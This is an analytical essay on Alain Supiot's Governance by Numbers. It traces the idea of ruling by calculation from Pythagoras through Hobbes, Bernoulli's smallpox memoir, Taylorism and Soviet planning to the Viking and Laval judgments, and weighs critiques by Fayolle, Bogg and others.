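# Alain Supiot's history of rule by numbers, from the clock to cybernetics

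## Supiot's book and its contrast between law and numbers

*Governance by Numbers* (2015; English translation by Saskia Brown, 2017) is a work of legal history and theory by the French jurist Alain Supiot. Supiot argues that Western societies increasingly steer people and institutions by measurable targets and indicators, where they once relied on laws that bind everyone equally. He calls this governance by numbers and traces it to an old hope that calculation could bring harmony to social life.

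Supiot is a labour lawyer and legal theorist. He taught at Poitiers and Nantes until 2012, when he was elected to the chair of Social State and Globalization: Legal Analysis of Solidarities at the Collège de France, a Paris institution that offers public lectures and awards no degrees. He held the chair until 2019. The book's two parts correspond to his first two courses there, *From government by laws to governance by numbers* (2012–13) and *Figures of allegiance* (2013–14). In his review *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix*, Alan Bogg (2019), also a labour lawyer, compares the book's scale to that of a Mahler symphony but disputes some of its main conclusions.

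In outline, Supiot (2017) argues in *Governance by Numbers* that Greek citizens formed the ideal of a city that gives itself its own laws, and that Roman jurists and medieval popes made law into a technique of government. Meanwhile, the followers of Pythagoras kept alive a belief that number orders everything. In the seventeenth century, Europeans began to picture the state as a machine like the clock, and industrialists later organised factories on the same model. Soviet planners turned law into an instrument of calculation, and neoliberal thinkers did something similar when they treated law itself as a product on a market. The computer then supplied a new picture, in which managers set people targets and leave them to adjust their own conduct. In the words of the book's summary, "Programmes supplant legislation, and governance displaces government". Paradoxically, people who can no longer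 count on a law common to all then pledge allegiance to someone stronger, much as vassals once did.

### A rule from outside the parties

Supiot's argument rests on a contrast between two sources of authority, which he approaches in *Governance by numbers in the modern day* through a lecture by Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine. Canguilhem argued that a living body carries its own norms. A doctor knows what good eyesight is, and the difficulty is the cataract. In society, by contrast, anyone can recognise poverty or violence, but people disagree about what justice would look like. Canguilhem concluded that a society cannot regulate itself as an organism does, and that justice has to come from somewhere else.

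Supiot finds that "somewhere else" in an impartial third party, such as the parent quarrelling children turn to or the judge adults turn to. This works only if both sides accept that the third party stands above them and speaks a language they share. In an interview on the site of the Collège de France (2022), he says the challenge facing every society is to get people to exchange words instead of blows.

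Supiot argues that the third party gets this standing from faith in truths that nobody can prove. His main example is equal human dignity. People differ in strength, health and wealth, and no measurement would show them to be equal, yet the law treats their equal dignity as true and imposes it on everyone. Supiot calls such a foundation dogmatic, but he doesn't mean this as a criticism. Western law is also a human tool that people can deliberately change. A reader who does not share the faith may well ask why the rule should bind him, and Supiot's answer depends on debate.

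Supiot's model is the Greek assembly, as the historian Jean-Pierre Vernant described it. The participants, often only the free men of a city, form a circle and place a sceptre in the middle to represent power. Each has an equal right to speak. Whoever wants to speak steps forward and takes the sceptre, and he must then set aside his own interests and say what he believes is just for the whole city. When he has finished, he puts the sceptre back and becomes a private individual again. Supiot admits that this arrangement is fragile, since it depends on the political virtue that Montesquieu described as "a renunciation of the self, which is never pleasant".

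People also defer to numbers because they look like reports of fact that nobody needs to argue for, even though every count depends on an earlier decision about what to count. Bourdeau (2017), in *un essai original d'analyse juridique*, takes an example from the book: before officials can count accidents at work, they must decide what an accident at work is and whether a suicide can be one. In court, two sides would contest that point in public. Jacky Fayolle (2016), in *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique ?*, quotes at length Supiot's complaint that statisticians make such decisions out of public view and without comparable rules of procedure, which gives their statements a dogmatic force of their own. On this view, both law and statistics rest on something unproved, which lawyers acknowledge and statisticians do not.

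An eighteenth-century dispute over whether the state should make smallpox inoculation compulsory illustrates the contrast. Compulsory inoculation would check the disease but kill some of the people inoculated. According to Supiot, most enlightened thinkers held that government should follow the scientific data. He names d'Alembert as the one philosopher who objected that calculations from imperfect data could not settle a human problem of this kind.

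Fayolle, who reviews the book from the statisticians' side, thinks the contrast is too sharp. French and European laws protect the independence of public statisticians, and bodies that include outsiders now deliberate over statistical categories, though he concedes that this process is unfinished. He also notes that Supiot becomes more even-handed near the end of the book, where he warns that idolatry of the Law can do as much harm as idolatry of Numbers and calls for adversarial debate over any figure that carries normative force. If people can argue over an indicator as they do over a statute, the real distinction is whether a norm can be contested before a third party. An openly disputed price index would then be closer to law than a decree no one can challenge. This version of Supiot's contrast is more defensible, but his history often relies on the simpler one between law and numbers.

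### Government, governance, heteronomy, imaginary

Supiot uses four terms in senses of his own. For him, government requires a distance between those who rule and those who obey, and a norm that both recognise. Government *by laws* also requires the rulers to obey the same laws as everyone else. For example, the state sets a speed limit, and the police may fine the minister of transport like any other driver.

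Governance closes that distance. Suppose an insurer puts a device in a car, scores the driver's braking and sets the premium by the score. Nobody orders the driver to slow down, but the driver does so to improve the score. In the passage Bogg quotes from the English edition, government "relies on subordinating individuals", whereas governance "relies on programming them". The driver keeps some freedom, and the insurer influences how the driver uses it instead of limiting it.

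Heteronomy means being subject to a rule that comes from outside and above the parties. A landlord and a tenant may agree on almost any rent, but they cannot agree to ignore the fire regulations. Supiot holds that governance tends to erase such rules, because each person comes to internalize the norm as a target or a calculation of advantage.

An imaginary is the shared picture through which an age understands nature, people and institutions. Someone who feels like a cog at work, or needs to recharge over the weekend, is drawing on one. The term has a history in the work of the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whose book on the "imaginary institution of society" Supiot cites. Supiot writes in *État social et mondialisation*, his summary of the 2012–13 course, that power stations, Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* and labour law all came out of a single industrial imaginary, in which the universe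 is a vast clockwork of weights and forces.

### Pythagoras, Plato and Aristotle

Both sides of the contrast began in Greece. The Athenians first called their fundamental laws *thesmos*, from a verb meaning to set down. Around the turn of the fifth century BC, as democracy arrived, *nomos* replaced it. Supiot interprets this change as a shift from law imposed from outside to law that citizens give themselves. The shift created a problem that later jurists never fully resolved, because no god guarantees a law made by humans. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the character Callicles says that the weak invented laws to frighten the strong into giving up their natural advantage.

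Roman jurists dealt with the difficulty by making law a matter for experts, who interpreted each statute. The drawback, on Supiot's account, was that law became a technique as useful to a monarchy or an oligarchy as to a democracy. In the eleventh century Pope Gregory VII claimed the power to make new laws for all Christendom, and the movement he led separated law from theology. Supiot places the true origin of the Western legal tradition there. His ideal is therefore much narrower than law in general. He also devotes a lecture to the Chinese Legalists, among them Han Fei in the third century BC, who advised princes to control their subjects by punishments and rewards. That too was rule through laws, but with no suggestion that the laws bound the prince.

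The hope of ruling by numbers instead of laws begins with music. The slides for the Collège de France course *Du gouvernement par les lois à la gouvernance par les nombres* describe a discovery traditionally credited to Pythagoras. Among strings of length 12, 9, 8 and 6, the longest and shortest, in the ratio 2:1, sound an octave apart. Lengths of 9 and 6, or 3:2, give a fifth, and lengths of 8 and 6, or 4:3, give a fourth. Intervals that please the ear thus correspond to ratios of the first four whole numbers. Those numbers add up to ten, which the Pythagoreans revered in a triangular figure called the tetraktys. It took a large assumption to go from there to the belief that everything follows number. Pythagoras's heirs, as Supiot describes them, looked for the same numerical order in the heavens, in ethics and in law.

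Supiot names Plato among the main thinkers who passed on this belief. He also draws on Plato for the rule of law, and the slides quote the passage of the *Laws* in which a city is safe only where its leaders make themselves slaves of the laws. In the same dialogue, Plato sets the number of households in the ideal city at 5,040 because that number has so many divisors. Both ideals appear in the same book, which is a reason to be wary of assuming from the start that they are opposed.

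In Supiot's account, Aristotle represents resistance to rule by numbers. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a builder and a shoemaker who do different work and need each other's products. This need holds the community together and makes a house comparable with a quantity of shoes. Money stands in for need. Aristotle derives its Greek name, *nomisma*, from *nomos* (law), and adds that people can change money or withdraw it from use, since it exists by law and not by nature. Supiot concludes that for Aristotle the common measure of goods rests on law, and that money cannot express a just price by itself.

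This is a fair reading, but the slides also show how much arithmetic Aristotle admits. He defines a just distribution as one in which shares are proportional to contributions. He compares a judge correcting a wrong to someone evening out a line cut into unequal pieces. If the pieces measure seven and three units, the judge takes two from the longer and adds them to the shorter. Aristotle accepts that a just decision can take numerical form. But the judge cannot use arithmetic to decide what counts as a contribution or a loss, which is close to the point about accidents at work.

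### What kind of history this is

Supiot treats law as a fact of culture, like technology, religion or art, and studies institutions to find the images that guided the people who built them. His history follows a succession of these images, but it does not depend on each stage having caused the next, or on a line of influence from Pythagoras to modern performance indicators. He rejects the idea that legal cultures have a fixed essence, and he also warns against reducing a legal text to its social or economic context.

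His language is not always so careful. According to the summary of the English edition, the dream of harmony by numbers "shaped both Taylorism and Soviet Planning", which is a causal claim. Fayolle finds that the thesis looks mono-causal, because Supiot blames governance by numbers for so many present ills that he loses sight of conflicts within societies. Bogg similarly objects that the very long view obscures the separate strands of contemporary law, especially when a few landmark judgments have to represent a whole field.

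The best evidence for a history of this kind is a text in which the builders of an institution use the image themselves, as Hobbes does when he likens the state to an artificial man. Resemblances that the historian notices afterwards are weaker evidence. Supiot observes that merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping in the same period in which painters worked out the laws of perspective, and that both gave an image a new kind of objectivity. This parallel does not establish that either group drew on the other. He also finds the old belief in harmony by calculation in Article 151 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, where the internal market is expected to favour the "harmonisation" of social systems. But the same sentence, which the slides reproduce, relies equally on the approximation of national laws, so the article is at best partial evidence of that belief.

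In *The New Politics of Numbers*, Mennicken and Salais likewise describe a shift in public services from "government by democracy" to "governance by numbers". This supports Supiot's account of the most recent stage, but it is not evidence for the ancient origins he describes.

Supiot contrasts numbers with democratic debate, so evidence that numbers helped create that debate would count against him. Athens may be such a case. A review in Books and Ideas (2025) of a study by the French scholars Ismard and Macé discusses, under the heading "Reform by numbers", how Cleisthenes reorganised the Athenian people in order to mix them. He replaced four old tribes with ten new ones, each of which sent fifty men to a council of five hundred. Supiot dates the arrival of *nomos* to almost exactly the same time.

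Comparison with other civilisations would be a harder test. Supiot grants that fascination with numbers seems universal, and mentions India, the Arab world and China before confining himself to Europe. If scholars elsewhere shared the hope but their rulers never built anything like governance by numbers, the hope alone cannot explain what happened in the West. Much of the explanation would then have to lie in the machines and workplaces through which Europeans put that hope into practice.

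## From the mechanical clock to the Taylorist factory

The mechanical clock was the first machine that mattered in this history. A falling weight turns a drum, toothed wheels carry the motion to the hands, and a catch stops and frees the wheels at regular intervals so that the weight cannot drop all at once. The clock runs without anyone giving orders, because each part is pushed by another in proportions that the maker fixed in advance. People who pictured the universe as a clock could still believe in God as the clockmaker. The Collège de France slides illustrate the idea with the astronomical clock of Strasbourg Cathedral, which calculates the date of Easter every New Year's Eve. Its case dates from the sixteenth century, but Jean-Baptiste Schwilgué built the Easter mechanism in the nineteenth.

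The clock suited law because Europeans were coming to use the word "law" for both legal rules and regularities in nature. A legal rule still stands when someone breaks it, whereas a single real exception refutes a law of nature. Rey (2017), in *La confusion des lois*, argues that scientists from the late seventeenth century onwards called their equations laws despite this difference because they took God to be the legislator in both cases. On this view, planets always obey because they have no freedom, while people are free and often disobey. A ruler who made good laws could therefore claim to imitate the way God governed the heavens, and Supiot accordingly ties the clock to government by laws. But a reformer who took the comparison literally would want subjects who were unable to disobey.

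### Hobbes's artificial man

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, while living in exile in Paris. In its introduction, he describes life as a motion of limbs that begins in some principal part inside the body. Since a watch also moves itself, by springs and wheels, he asks why we should not say that it has an artificial life. He then argues that human art goes further and imitates man himself by creating the commonwealth, or state, an artificial man whose purpose is to protect natural ones.

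| In a watch | In a natural man | In the commonwealth |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Heart | No counterpart |
| Strings | Nerves | Reward and punishment |
| Wheels | Joints | Magistrates and other officers |
| No counterpart | Soul | Sovereignty |
| No counterpart | Reason and will | Equity and laws |
| No counterpart | Memory | Counsellors |
| No counterpart | Strength | Wealth of the members |
| No counterpart | Health, sickness, death | Concord, sedition, civil war |
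| The artificer's design | God's "Let us make man" | The covenants that first united the parts |

Reward and punishment are the mechanism that connects every officer to the sovereign and moves him to do his duty, as nerves move a joint. But the comparison with the watch holds only for the first three rows. Hobbes has a soul, not a spring, set the state moving, and he makes laws its reason and will, which no watch has. This supports Supiot's view that the machine image did not at first displace law.

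However, this kind of law is weaker than Supiot's ideal, which also binds rulers. Hobbes argues later in *Leviathan* that the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, since he can repeal them whenever he likes. In that respect Hobbes is closer to the Chinese Legalists than to the Athenian assembly.

Supiot finds in Hobbes's introduction a physical theory of human beings, not just a metaphor. In his reading, people who take themselves for machines build a government in their own image. Bhorat (2019), in *Automata in the Political Thought of Thomas Hobbes*, objects to treating Hobbes as a simply mechanistic thinker. Hobbes never described his own thought that way, and his classification of the sciences puts mechanics and politics under separate headings. The self-moving watch also conflicts with his physics. In *De Corpore* he holds that a body moves only when another moving body touches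 it, so somebody outside must start the machine. Bhorat identifies this person with the "very able Architect" that Hobbes says people need if their state is to last.

These corrections are useful, but they do not undermine Supiot's main point, and Bhorat even supplies new evidence for it. Hobbes was already using the clock as a model for investigating the state in 1647, four years before *Leviathan*. In the preface he added to the second edition of *De Cive* that year, he compares his method to the study of an automatic clock, whose parts one must examine separately for their material, shape and motion.

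Bhorat's own conclusion is harder to fit into Supiot's scheme. On this reading, the commonwealth first frightens its subjects into keeping their covenants, but must then lead them to want knowledge of causes, because ignorant people blame the government for their misfortunes. A state that shapes its subjects' desires in this way looks rather like what Supiot calls governance, but three centuries before he places it. I would not rely much on this argument, because Bhorat assembles it from scattered passages and fear is much more prominent in *Leviathan*.

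### Numbers with legal force

Over the same centuries, numbers acquired legal force. Supiot traces this through four uses, which Fayolle lists in *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l'histoire* as accounting, administering, judging and legislating. Law and calculation mixed in all four, and Supiot warns that simply opposing the two hides this.

Medieval merchants imposed on themselves a duty to keep accounts. In double-entry bookkeeping, the merchant records every transaction twice, so that the two sides must balance. Luca Pacioli described the method in a book printed in Venice in 1494. Supiot considers double-entry bookkeeping the first modern institution to give numbers the status of legal truth. It also made money a common measure for things not yet sold, including goods a merchant only expected to receive. Yet the law kept some control over the figures. The French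 commercial code, quoted in the Collège de France slides, requires accounts to give a faithful picture of a business. If an accounting rule would falsify that picture, the business must depart from the rule and explain why.

Administrators counted people and wealth, as Roman officials had done, and in the eighteenth century some of them began to look for laws in the results. Johann Peter Süssmilch, a Prussian pastor, reported in 1741 that 21 boys are born for every 20 girls, and took the steady ratio as proof of God's good order. Adolphe Quetelet later extended the search to marriages, suicides and murders. According to Supiot, this research helped to justify laws protecting workers by showing that death rates varied with wealth and working conditions. But it also led eugenicists to treat the statistically normal as a standard for human beings, and many countries passed laws to sterilise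 people who fell short of it.

In court, a judge weighs testimony by asking who gives it, under what conditions, and how believable the fact is. Condorcet, Laplace and others tried to replace this with calculation. One of Laplace's problems concerns a witness who reports which number was drawn from an urn. If the witness is honest nine times in ten and accurate nine times in ten, and the urn holds many numbers, the chance that the report is true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Supiot remarks that the calculator now takes the judge's place as impartial third party. But somebody still has to decide that this witness deserves 0.9, because the formula doesn't supply that figure. French criminal courts did not adopt the method. Their judges decide by personal conviction, on evidence that both sides have been able to dispute.

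### Bernoulli and d'Alembert on smallpox

Governments bring numbers into legislation when they base a policy on estimated risks. Supiot suggests that smallpox inoculation prompted the first debate about whether this was legitimate. To inoculate a healthy person, doctors infected them with matter from a smallpox sore, which usually caused a mild illness and lifelong immunity but occasionally killed the patient.

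Daniel Bernoulli, a mathematician and physician in Basel, sent a memoir on smallpox mortality to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1760. An English version appears in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*. Bernoulli assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and that it kills one in eight of those infected. He combined these assumptions with a table of deaths by age that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled for Breslau.

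Let *P* be the number of people alive at age *x*, and *s* the number of them who have not had smallpox. In a short time *dx*, *s dx*/8 people catch the disease and *s dx*/64 die of it. Bernoulli assumed that other causes of death strike people equally whether or not they have had smallpox. From this he derived

*s* = 8*P* / (7*e*^(*x*/8) + 1).

Of 1,300 newborns, 1,000 are alive at age one, and according to the formula, 896 of them can still catch smallpox. Bernoulli could then calculate the smallpox deaths in each year and how many people would be alive if no one died of smallpox. At age 25 there would be 644 survivors instead of 565. Average lifespan would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

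He next allowed for deaths from inoculation. If it killed one newborn in 200, which he thought a very pessimistic figure, average life would still be 29 years 7 months. To find the break-even point, he compared the total years lived by the 1,300 children, 34,605 with smallpox and 38,706 without. If inoculation kills one child in *N*, the gain disappears when 38,706 × (1 − 1/*N*) = 34,605, so *N* is about 9.4. Inoculation could therefore kill more than a tenth of newborns before average life fell below its level with smallpox.

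Bernoulli argued that society would benefit even at that death rate, because the loss would fall on "children useless to the State" while more people reached a productive age. He concluded that both princes and fathers should favour inoculation by all possible means. He did not spell out a legal obligation, so Supiot goes a little beyond this text when he describes the debate as one about compulsion.

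Jean le Rond d'Alembert criticised the memoir before the Academy in November 1760. Diderot reports in *On the Probabilities* that d'Alembert suspected a hidden flaw in the ordinary rule for decisions under risk, which is to multiply each gain or loss by its probability and add up the results. For a parent, the danger of inoculation falls within the next few weeks, while much of the benefit is extra years of life in the distant future. The rule gives a year the same weight whenever it comes. D'Alembert thought that a state concerned with its total population might reason this way, but that a parent deciding for one child need not.

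D'Alembert also questioned what an average life is. In *On the Duration of Life*, he distinguishes the mean lifespan from the age by which half of a group has died, and notes that the two give different results. In Bernoulli's own figures, removing smallpox adds about three years to the mean, but raises the age by which half a generation has died from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months. A legislator cannot decide by mathematics alone which of these gains to use.

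*Les hasards de la variole* (2011) presents d'Alembert as an exemplary sceptic about applying probability to decisions on human life, but he did not oppose inoculation or calculation as such. In *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) consider many of his criticisms unreasonable, but credit him with an alternative method based on recorded deaths from a disease at each age. This method applies more widely than Bernoulli's, which works only for infections that leave survivors immune. Dietz and Heesterbeek also show that the doubts about the data were justified. Deaths in The Hague between 1755 and 1769 suggest that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven, whereas Bernoulli had assumed it was constant.

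The episode is thus less of a contest between judgement and calculation than Supiot makes it. Bernoulli asked only that nobody decide without "all the knowledge which a little analysis and calculation can provide". Despite his figures, inoculation never became widespread in France, as ThatsMaths' *The End of Smallpox* (2012) notes. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, banned it within towns until the faculties of medicine and theology had given their opinions.

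### Taylor's stopwatch

For Supiot, the clock image reached its fullest form in the factory, where managers treated the worker as one gear in a system of weights and forces. In his Collège de France slides, stills from *Metropolis* and Chaplin's *Modern Times* come soon after the text of *Leviathan*, but this sequence shows only a resemblance. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor provides a more concrete link, because his managers timed work with a watch.

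In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor explains how to conduct a time study. The investigator finds ten or fifteen men who are especially good at a job and breaks their work down into elementary movements. He times each movement with a stopwatch, drops the useless ones, and combines the quickest of the rest into a single standard method. A planning department then decides how to do the job, instead of the workers, and gives each man written instructions, usually a day ahead, that state what he is to do, how, and in exactly how much time. Taylor thought this division fair to both sides, since managers took over work they had left to the men, and wages rose with output.

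Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where labourers carried 92-pound bars of iron up a plank into railway cars. Taylor writes that they loaded about 12½ long tons per man per day, and that his studies showed a first-class man could load 47½, or more than 1,100 bars. He explains this figure by a law of fatigue, according to which a man carrying bars of this weight can be under load for only 43 percent of the day. A labourer whom Taylor calls Schmidt agreed to follow instructions exactly in return for $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A supervisor with a watch told him when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down, and Taylor says that Schmidt met the target from the first day.

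Historians have since found that much of this is unreliable. In *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's story with records from the time. Taylor's assistants had picked ten strong men and timed them loading at full speed, a pace they put at about 75 tons a day. They then subtracted 40 percent for rest and delays, which gives 45 tons, but no measurement supported the 40 percent. Schmidt was a real labourer named Henry Noll, but few others could keep up anything like his pace.

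The quota therefore looked like a discovery about the human body, although it depended heavily on a decision that the loaders had no chance to dispute. This case is the period's strongest support for Supiot's complaint about numbers. Even here, law did not disappear. Supiot argues that the welfare state left the dehumanising organisation of work in place but compensated for it with laws that protected workers' health and income.

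### Foreshadowing, exact counts and the right to challenge a figure

Fayolle, of INSEE, the French national statistics office, thinks Supiot reads the present back into the past, so that each early use of numbers "prefigures" today's governance by numbers, as though history had been heading there all along. In Fayolle's caricature of this account, Pascal opens Pandora's box with his wager on the existence of God, and Laplace and Condorcet are almost the forerunners of traders at their keyboards. Fayolle prefers the account of Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics on whom Supiot also draws. Desrosières describes several kinds of state, including liberal, welfare and Keynesian ones, that used statistics for different purposes. Their practices overlapped more than they succeeded one another.

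The evidence favours Fayolle on this point. Bernoulli's memoir led to no policy, French courts declined to calculate the truth of testimony, and the same mortality tables could support either workers' protection or eugenics. Supiot can still make the more modest claim that the idea of ruling by calculation was available long before anyone could put it into practice.

Fayolle also objects to Supiot's rule that social science may quantify only what can be exactly counted, and must never rely on models that derive general laws from partial measurements of dissimilar facts. Fayolle compares this to banning abstract painting on the ground that only figurative painting has any relation to reality. Taken literally, the rule would exclude Bernoulli's memoir and cast doubt on ordinary sample surveys. It is also hard to reconcile with Supiot's sympathy for the welfare state. Compulsory social insurance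 depends on estimating risks across large populations, and Supiot himself acknowledges that progress in quantification went together with the project of a uniform and universal law.

An exact count also doesn't protect anyone from bad reasoning. Fayolle points out that statisticians study the spread of cases as well as their average, and that turning a common characteristic into a binding norm requires a further, non-statistical step. For example, most religious believers in France are Catholic, but this is no argument against the country's secular laws.

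Supiot's closing warning against worshipping either law or numbers is easier to defend. He observes that the force of law has been tempered by subjecting even legislators to outside scrutiny, and he proposes the same for numbers. Wherever a figure has normative force, the adversarial principle should govern how experts produce and interpret it. In French law, this principle means that each side can see and answer the other's evidence before anyone decides.

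Fayolle fully accepts the proposal. At Bethlehem, it would have given the loaders the timing sheets and a chance to ask where the 40 percent came from. In the smallpox debate, it would have let parents contest the assumption that a lost infant and a surviving adult can be entered in the same sum. People can use such a right only if they have access to the data and to somebody who understands the methods, and Fayolle adds that researchers should provide both. But if a court or a public body can examine an estimate in this way, there is little reason to forbid estimates altogether.

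## Soviet planning, the market and the claim that they converge

In newspaper articles of 1913 and 1914, Lenin attacked Taylor's scientific management as a refined way of sweating workers and enslaving them to the machine. By April 1918 he was governing a country in economic collapse, and in *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government* he called Taylor's system a combination of refined brutality and great scientific achievement. He wrote that Russia should study it, teach it and adapt it to its own ends. He blamed the brutality on capitalism and assumed that a workers' state could keep the science without the brutality.

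If a planning department can set each labourer's task a day ahead, a government may hope to do the same for a whole country. This fits Supiot's claim that a single scientistic vision shaped both Taylorism and Soviet planning. In a speech from December 1920, included in the Collège de France slides, Lenin looked forward to a happy time with ever less politics, when engineers and agronomists would do the talking. This developed Friedrich Engels's 1878 prediction that the government of persons would give way to the administration of things. Two months after the speech, the Soviet government founded Gosplan, the state planning committee.

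### A target in tonnes

In the system that took shape around 1930, the party leadership chose the priorities, such as more steel or more tractors, and Gosplan turned them into provisional output figures for each branch of the economy. Ministries divided the figures among their enterprises, which replied with what they could produce and what materials they would need. For each major product, Gosplan then compared the expected supply with the planned uses. If the planned uses of steel exceeded the supply, Gosplan had to raise somebody's target or cut somebody's allocation, and every change upset the balance for other products. The final figures went back to the enterprises as orders, and managers earned bonuses for meeting them.

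Suppose a factory must produce 1,000 tonnes of saucepans a year, and its presses can stamp 400,000 pans a year of any size. Households want one-kilogram pans, but 400,000 of those weigh only 400 tonnes. So the director makes three-kilogram cauldrons instead and produces 1,200 tonnes, 120 percent of the target. He collects his bonus, the ministry reports a success, and the warehouses fill with cauldrons that nobody needs. If the planners then change the target to 400,000 pans, he can meet it with pans too small and thin to cook in. If they keep the target in tonnes, they may raise it to 1,200 because he has shown that he can reach it, so a cautious director would have stopped just above 1,000.

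In *Europe won over to the "communist market economy"*, Supiot (2008) makes the same complaint in general terms, arguing that Gosplan measured everyone's activity against quantities unconnected to the quality of the goods or to what people needed.

Soviet law made these quantities binding. Under Article 11 of the 1936 constitution, the state plan determined and directed economic life. A 1940 Moscow textbook by Golunsky and Strogovich, also quoted in the Collège de France slides, describes socialist legality as a means of action for the socialist state that can never obstruct its historic tasks. Two factories could sign a delivery contract and take a dispute over it to state arbitrators, but neither could rely on the contract against the plan. Using a distinction from the American legal historian Harold Berman, Supiot describes this as rule *by* law, in which rulers use laws, rather than the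 rule *of* law, in which laws also bind the rulers.

### The argument for convergence

According to Supiot, capitalists and communists both expected calculation to bring social harmony, but liberals left each individual to calculate, while communists tried to make one calculation for everybody. Classical liberals also knew that individual calculation depends on law. Before two merchants can bargain, somebody must settle who they are, what each owns and whether a promise is binding. In his course summary, Supiot pictures this as a three-dimensional world, with exchanges on a flat surface and the state above it. Soviet planners tried to build a two-dimensional one, in which law was only a means of carrying out the collective calculation.

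Supiot then argues that the neoliberals also came to treat law as an instrument. He concentrates on the "law and economics" movement, which developed at the University of Chicago. One of its standard tools is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of preventing an accident, *P* its probability and *L* the loss it would cause. Suppose a €100 railing would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a €20,000 injury. Then *PL* is €200, and the owner who did not install the railing is liable. If the railing had cost €300, the owner would not be liable. Bourdeau remarks that the formula turns the judge into an accountant. Members of the movement reason similarly about contracts, arguing that a party should break a promise if it can pay full damages and still be better off.

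Supiot also argues that both systems replace debate about what is just with calculation. The Soviet authorities listed Gosplan among the country's scientific and technical bodies, so economic decisions officially belonged to science. Supiot sees the same attitude in the West in the creation of a Nobel memorial prize for economics, first awarded in 1969. On this view, running an economy is a science, so voters should not interfere with it. His slides quote José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, who asked in February 2013 whether economic policy should be determined by "short-term electoral considerations" or by "what has to be done" for growth.

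Finally, both systems confuse what is with what ought to be. In the saucepan factory, the ministry takes a met target as proof that a need has been met. Supiot sees a similar mistake in how neoliberals think about the market. Property and contract are legal creations that a legislature can design in different ways for reasons of justice, but neoliberals treat them as facts of nature that leave nothing to decide.

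The first of these steps depends on a selective reading. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), a founding text of the movement, argues that if the price system worked without cost, a factory and its neighbours would bargain their way to the most valuable use of the land, whichever side the law favoured. That condition appears in the passage on Supiot's slides, and much of the article deals with real cases in which bargaining is expensive and the law's choice therefore matters. The Hand formula covers only negligence, and a judge who uses it to define reasonable care is still an impartial third party who can rule against the government.

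### Viking and Laval

Supiot gave an early form of the argument in the 2008 essay, an expansion of a short article he had published in *Le Monde* that January. He was responding to two judgments of the European Court of Justice. The Finnish company Viking wanted to re-register a ferry in Estonia to escape Finnish collective agreements. Laval, a Latvian builder, brought Latvian workers to Sweden and refused to honour the Swedish agreements. Trade unions used or threatened strikes, blockades and boycotts against both companies. In December 2007 the Court recognised the right to strike as part of Community law, but held that these actions restricted the companies' freedom to operate across borders, so the unions had to justify them by an overriding public interest. In Viking the Court left the national judge to decide whether the action was justified, while in Laval the Court itself ruled against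 the blockade.

Supiot objects that the judgments protect a company's freedom to choose the cheapest labour law. He also defends strikes as a way of arguing about justice. He writes that communist and corporatist regimes sometimes had generous social policies, but they imposed their idea of the common good from above and let no one contradict it. Western democracies accepted that workers could press a rival idea of justice from below. In his view, the Court now requires unions to respect an economic doctrine, as communist and corporatist regimes once did.

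He is especially troubled that the Court said respect for human dignity must be "reconciled" with economic freedoms, since a principle that can be weighed against profit is no longer beyond price. However, the Court took this language partly from its 2004 Omega judgment, where it weighed dignity against a company's freedom and allowed Germany to ban a commercial game of simulated killing because the game offended human dignity.

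Bogg shares Supiot's unease about the two judgments but finds this reading too economic. The Latvian builders had an interest in working in Sweden, and an agreement that priced their employer out of the market would have cost them the job. Bogg therefore sees a conflict between workers of different countries as well as between labour and capital. This weakens the comparison with Gosplan, because a court that must choose between two groups of workers cannot avoid a question of justice, even if it answers badly. Bogg also points to a long series of cases in which the same Court used the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to strengthen workers' rights over working time.

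The essay describes the resulting order as a hybrid that combines the market's competition, free trade and pursuit of individual advantage with communism's "limited democracy", use of law as a tool, obsession with quantities and gulf between rulers and ruled. Listing "limited democracy" as a borrowing from communism is odd, because the essay explains a few paragraphs earlier that the phrase is the economist Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek wanted to shield the market from elected politicians.

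Supiot also misattributes the essay's central phrase. He writes that Chinese leaders speak of a "communist market economy", but Article 15 of China's constitution uses *shehuizhuyi shichang jingji*, "socialist market economy". He admits this in a footnote, explaining that he preferred "communist" because Western readers associate "socialist" with mixed economies. The substitution matters because "communist" already suggests the Soviet inheritance that he is trying to establish. His later course summary uses the correct term.

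Kampourakis (2023), in *The market as an instrument of planning in sustainability capitalism*, describes how China's reformers came after 1976 to regard targets set purely by central planners as arbitrary and poorly suited to social needs. They kept control of prices for essential goods and let enterprises sell their surplus at market prices. This system is a hybrid of plan and market, but the reformers built it partly to escape the faults that Supiot finds in Gosplan.

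### From Gosplan to the Total Market

Supiot devotes a chapter to the argument, titled "The Law Geared to Numbers: From the Gosplan to the Total Market" in the English edition. By the Total Market he means an order in which everything, including national laws, competes as a product. People are "contracting particles" who constantly calculate their own advantage and trade accordingly. Supiot considers a financial trading floor the nearest approximation of this order, and high-frequency trading, where computers do the calculating, its perfect form.

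Supiot still distinguishes between the two systems. The plan drew its authority from a calculation, but it was imposed on people from outside, like a statute. In the Total Market, people internalize the norm and calculate for themselves. Supiot therefore places Soviet planning halfway between government by laws and governance by numbers. The distinction is less clear in the invented factory, where the director receives an order from above but makes cauldrons because he has worked out what will earn him a bonus. Soviet managers were already calculating within the plan, which makes them more like modern employees with performance targets than Supiot's distinction allows.

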